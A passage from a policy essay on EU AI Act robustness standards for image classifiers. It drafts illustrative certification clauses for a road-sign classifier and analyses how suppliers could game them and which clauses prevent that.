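The main alternative is a process-based rule, under which the provider analyses its risks, chooses a level of robustness and justifies the choice. The JRC brief tends to favour this approach for the AI Act. It expresses doubt that a standard can prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and calls instead for general requirements that make providers demonstrate that their chosen thresholds are appropriate. The draft cybersecurity standard from CEN-CENELEC says it will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal.

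Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to write safety plans. They add that good results are never guaranteed. The comparison with image classifiers is also imperfect. Governments can count illnesses and measure pollution, but there are few records of adversarial examples causing harm, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a provider's process was working.

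The rule also lets a provider choose a convenient level. A provider could certify its classifier at half a grey level, argue from a risk analysis that tampering is unlikely, and pass. Without a number to refer to, an assessor would have to argue the point case by case.

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. This division avoids most of the dispute. It seems the best option because the people who know what a misread road sign can cause would choose the threshold for road signs.

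EU vehicle law already combines a road test with documentation of difficult situations. Under the European Commission's regulation, a speed-limit system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three road types. The manufacturer must also identify difficult situations across the EU and document how its system handles them. To prevent either side from rigging the test, the parties agree on a route in advance, and the route must not be so extreme that it determines the result.

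These figures show that a legislator can set numerical requirements for reading road signs, but they do not cover attacks. The requirement applies only to signs without significant damage, including damage from vandalism, and only in weather that does not affect visibility. The system may also use map data, so a car could pass with a weak camera classifier.

### Model clauses for the road-sign classifier

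The following clauses could form part of a product profile. All the numbers are invented.

1. The supplier shall state the verified function, the perturbation set, the verification method, its software version, its time limit and its error rate. The function shall start from the stored 32×32 crop.
2. After the supplier has frozen the program, an independent assessor shall copy it from a car built for sale. The assessor shall photograph 3,000 different signs, chosen at random on the roads where the car will drive, and use one crop of each. The assessor shall then add signs until every speed-limit class has at least 200 crops. The supplier shall disclose all earlier attempts at the test.
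3. The assessor shall show with 95% confidence that the classifier misreads fewer than 2% of such signs. The classifier shall abstain on no more than 3% of the 3,000 crops.
4. The classifier shall read at least 60% of the 3,000 crops correctly with a certificate for all changes of up to 2/255 per value. In each speed-limit class, the share shall be at least 40%. Abstentions and timeouts count as failures.
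5. The assessor shall attack the 3,000 crops within the same budget, using the listed attacks and at least one designed for this classifier. The classifier shall still read at least 75% of the crops correctly. If an attack changes a certified answer, the product fails unless the error rate in clause 1 explains it.
6. The supplier shall report, for each speed-limit class, the certified accuracy against one sticker of 5×5 pixels.
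7. When the classifier abstains or the camera fails, the car shall tell the driver that it does not know the limit, and shall not raise its speed on its own. The assessor shall test this with every sign unread.
8. After any change to the weights, number format, image processing or camera, the assessor shall repeat clauses 2 to 5 and the supplier shall update the report in clause 6, unless the supplier proves that no answer changes. Every 12 months, the assessor shall repeat clause 5 and test a car bought from an ordinary dealer.

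The extra speed-limit signs in clause 2 count only towards the class results, because including them in the overall figures would give speed limits too much weight. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical cases more often, as long as they adjust the calculation.

The 60% in clause 4 is a few points below the best results on CIFAR-10. Road signs may be easier or harder to certify than those photographs, so a committee should measure several real products before it sets the threshold. A classifier whose true certified accuracy is exactly 60% would fail about half the time by chance, and one at 61.5% would pass about 95% of the time. With a limit of 100 seconds per crop, verifying the 3,000 crops would take at most 83 hours on one machine.

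The clauses omit one requirement of the earlier specification, a certificate for every crop the car receives. At a certified accuracy of about 60%, the car would treat more than a third of crops as unread, and drivers would soon ignore its warnings. A standard could add the requirement if certified accuracy in use came close to ordinary accuracy.

### One pass and one failure

Suppose two suppliers submit classifiers.

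| Measure | Required | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs misread, out of 3,000 | – | 33 | 24 |
| Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Below 2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Abstentions | At most 3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Certified accuracy | At least 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Certified accuracy in the worst speed-limit class | At least 40% | 52% | 31% |
| Accuracy under attack | At least 75% | 81% | 84% |
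| Certified answers changed by an attack | None | None | None |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Supplier B does worse than supplier A only on certified accuracy in the worst speed-limit class. Its verifier certified only 62 of 200 "speed limit 80" crops (31%). The 95% interval for that class runs from about 25% to 37%, below the required 40%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Without a minimum for each class, B would have passed with the higher score, despite a weak guarantee on a sign its classifier could confuse with "30".

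Supplier B can retrain its network and try again, but the assessor has to photograph new signs because B's engineers have learned from the first set. The assessor also has to account for the number of attempts. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about a 5% chance of passing clause 3 each time, so a supplier that could make 14 attempts in secret would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

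### How a supplier could comply emptily

Each trick in the next table would satisfy at least one clause if that clause stood alone.

| Trick | What it achieves | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "speed limit 50" for every image | A certificate for every crop at any budget | The error limit in clause 3 |
| Abstain on every difficult crop | Very few misread signs | The abstention limit in clause 3 and the counting rule in clause 4 |
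| Apply the budget of 2/255 after the software has multiplied all values by four | A proof that covers only half a grey level | The definition of the function in clause 1 |
| Train on the test signs | High accuracy on those signs only | The fresh sample in clause 2 |
| Submit a robust network and sell cars with a different one | Good results in the laboratory | The copy from a car built for sale in clause 2 and the dealer's car in clause 8 |
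| Mask the gradients | A high score under the listed attacks | The custom attack in clause 5 |
| Repeat the test until it succeeds by luck | A pass for a classifier that is too weak | The record of attempts in clause 2 |

The clauses have to work together. For example, without the random sample in clause 2 and the class minimum in clause 4, a supplier could reach the 60% threshold by testing mostly on "speed limit 50" signs.

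A supplier can still pass all eight clauses with a classifier that a single sticker defeats. Supplier A might report zero certified accuracy against stickers for every speed-limit class and keep its approval. Clause 6 only makes that weakness visible, so the carmaker would have to decide whether map data or a second sensor makes up for it.
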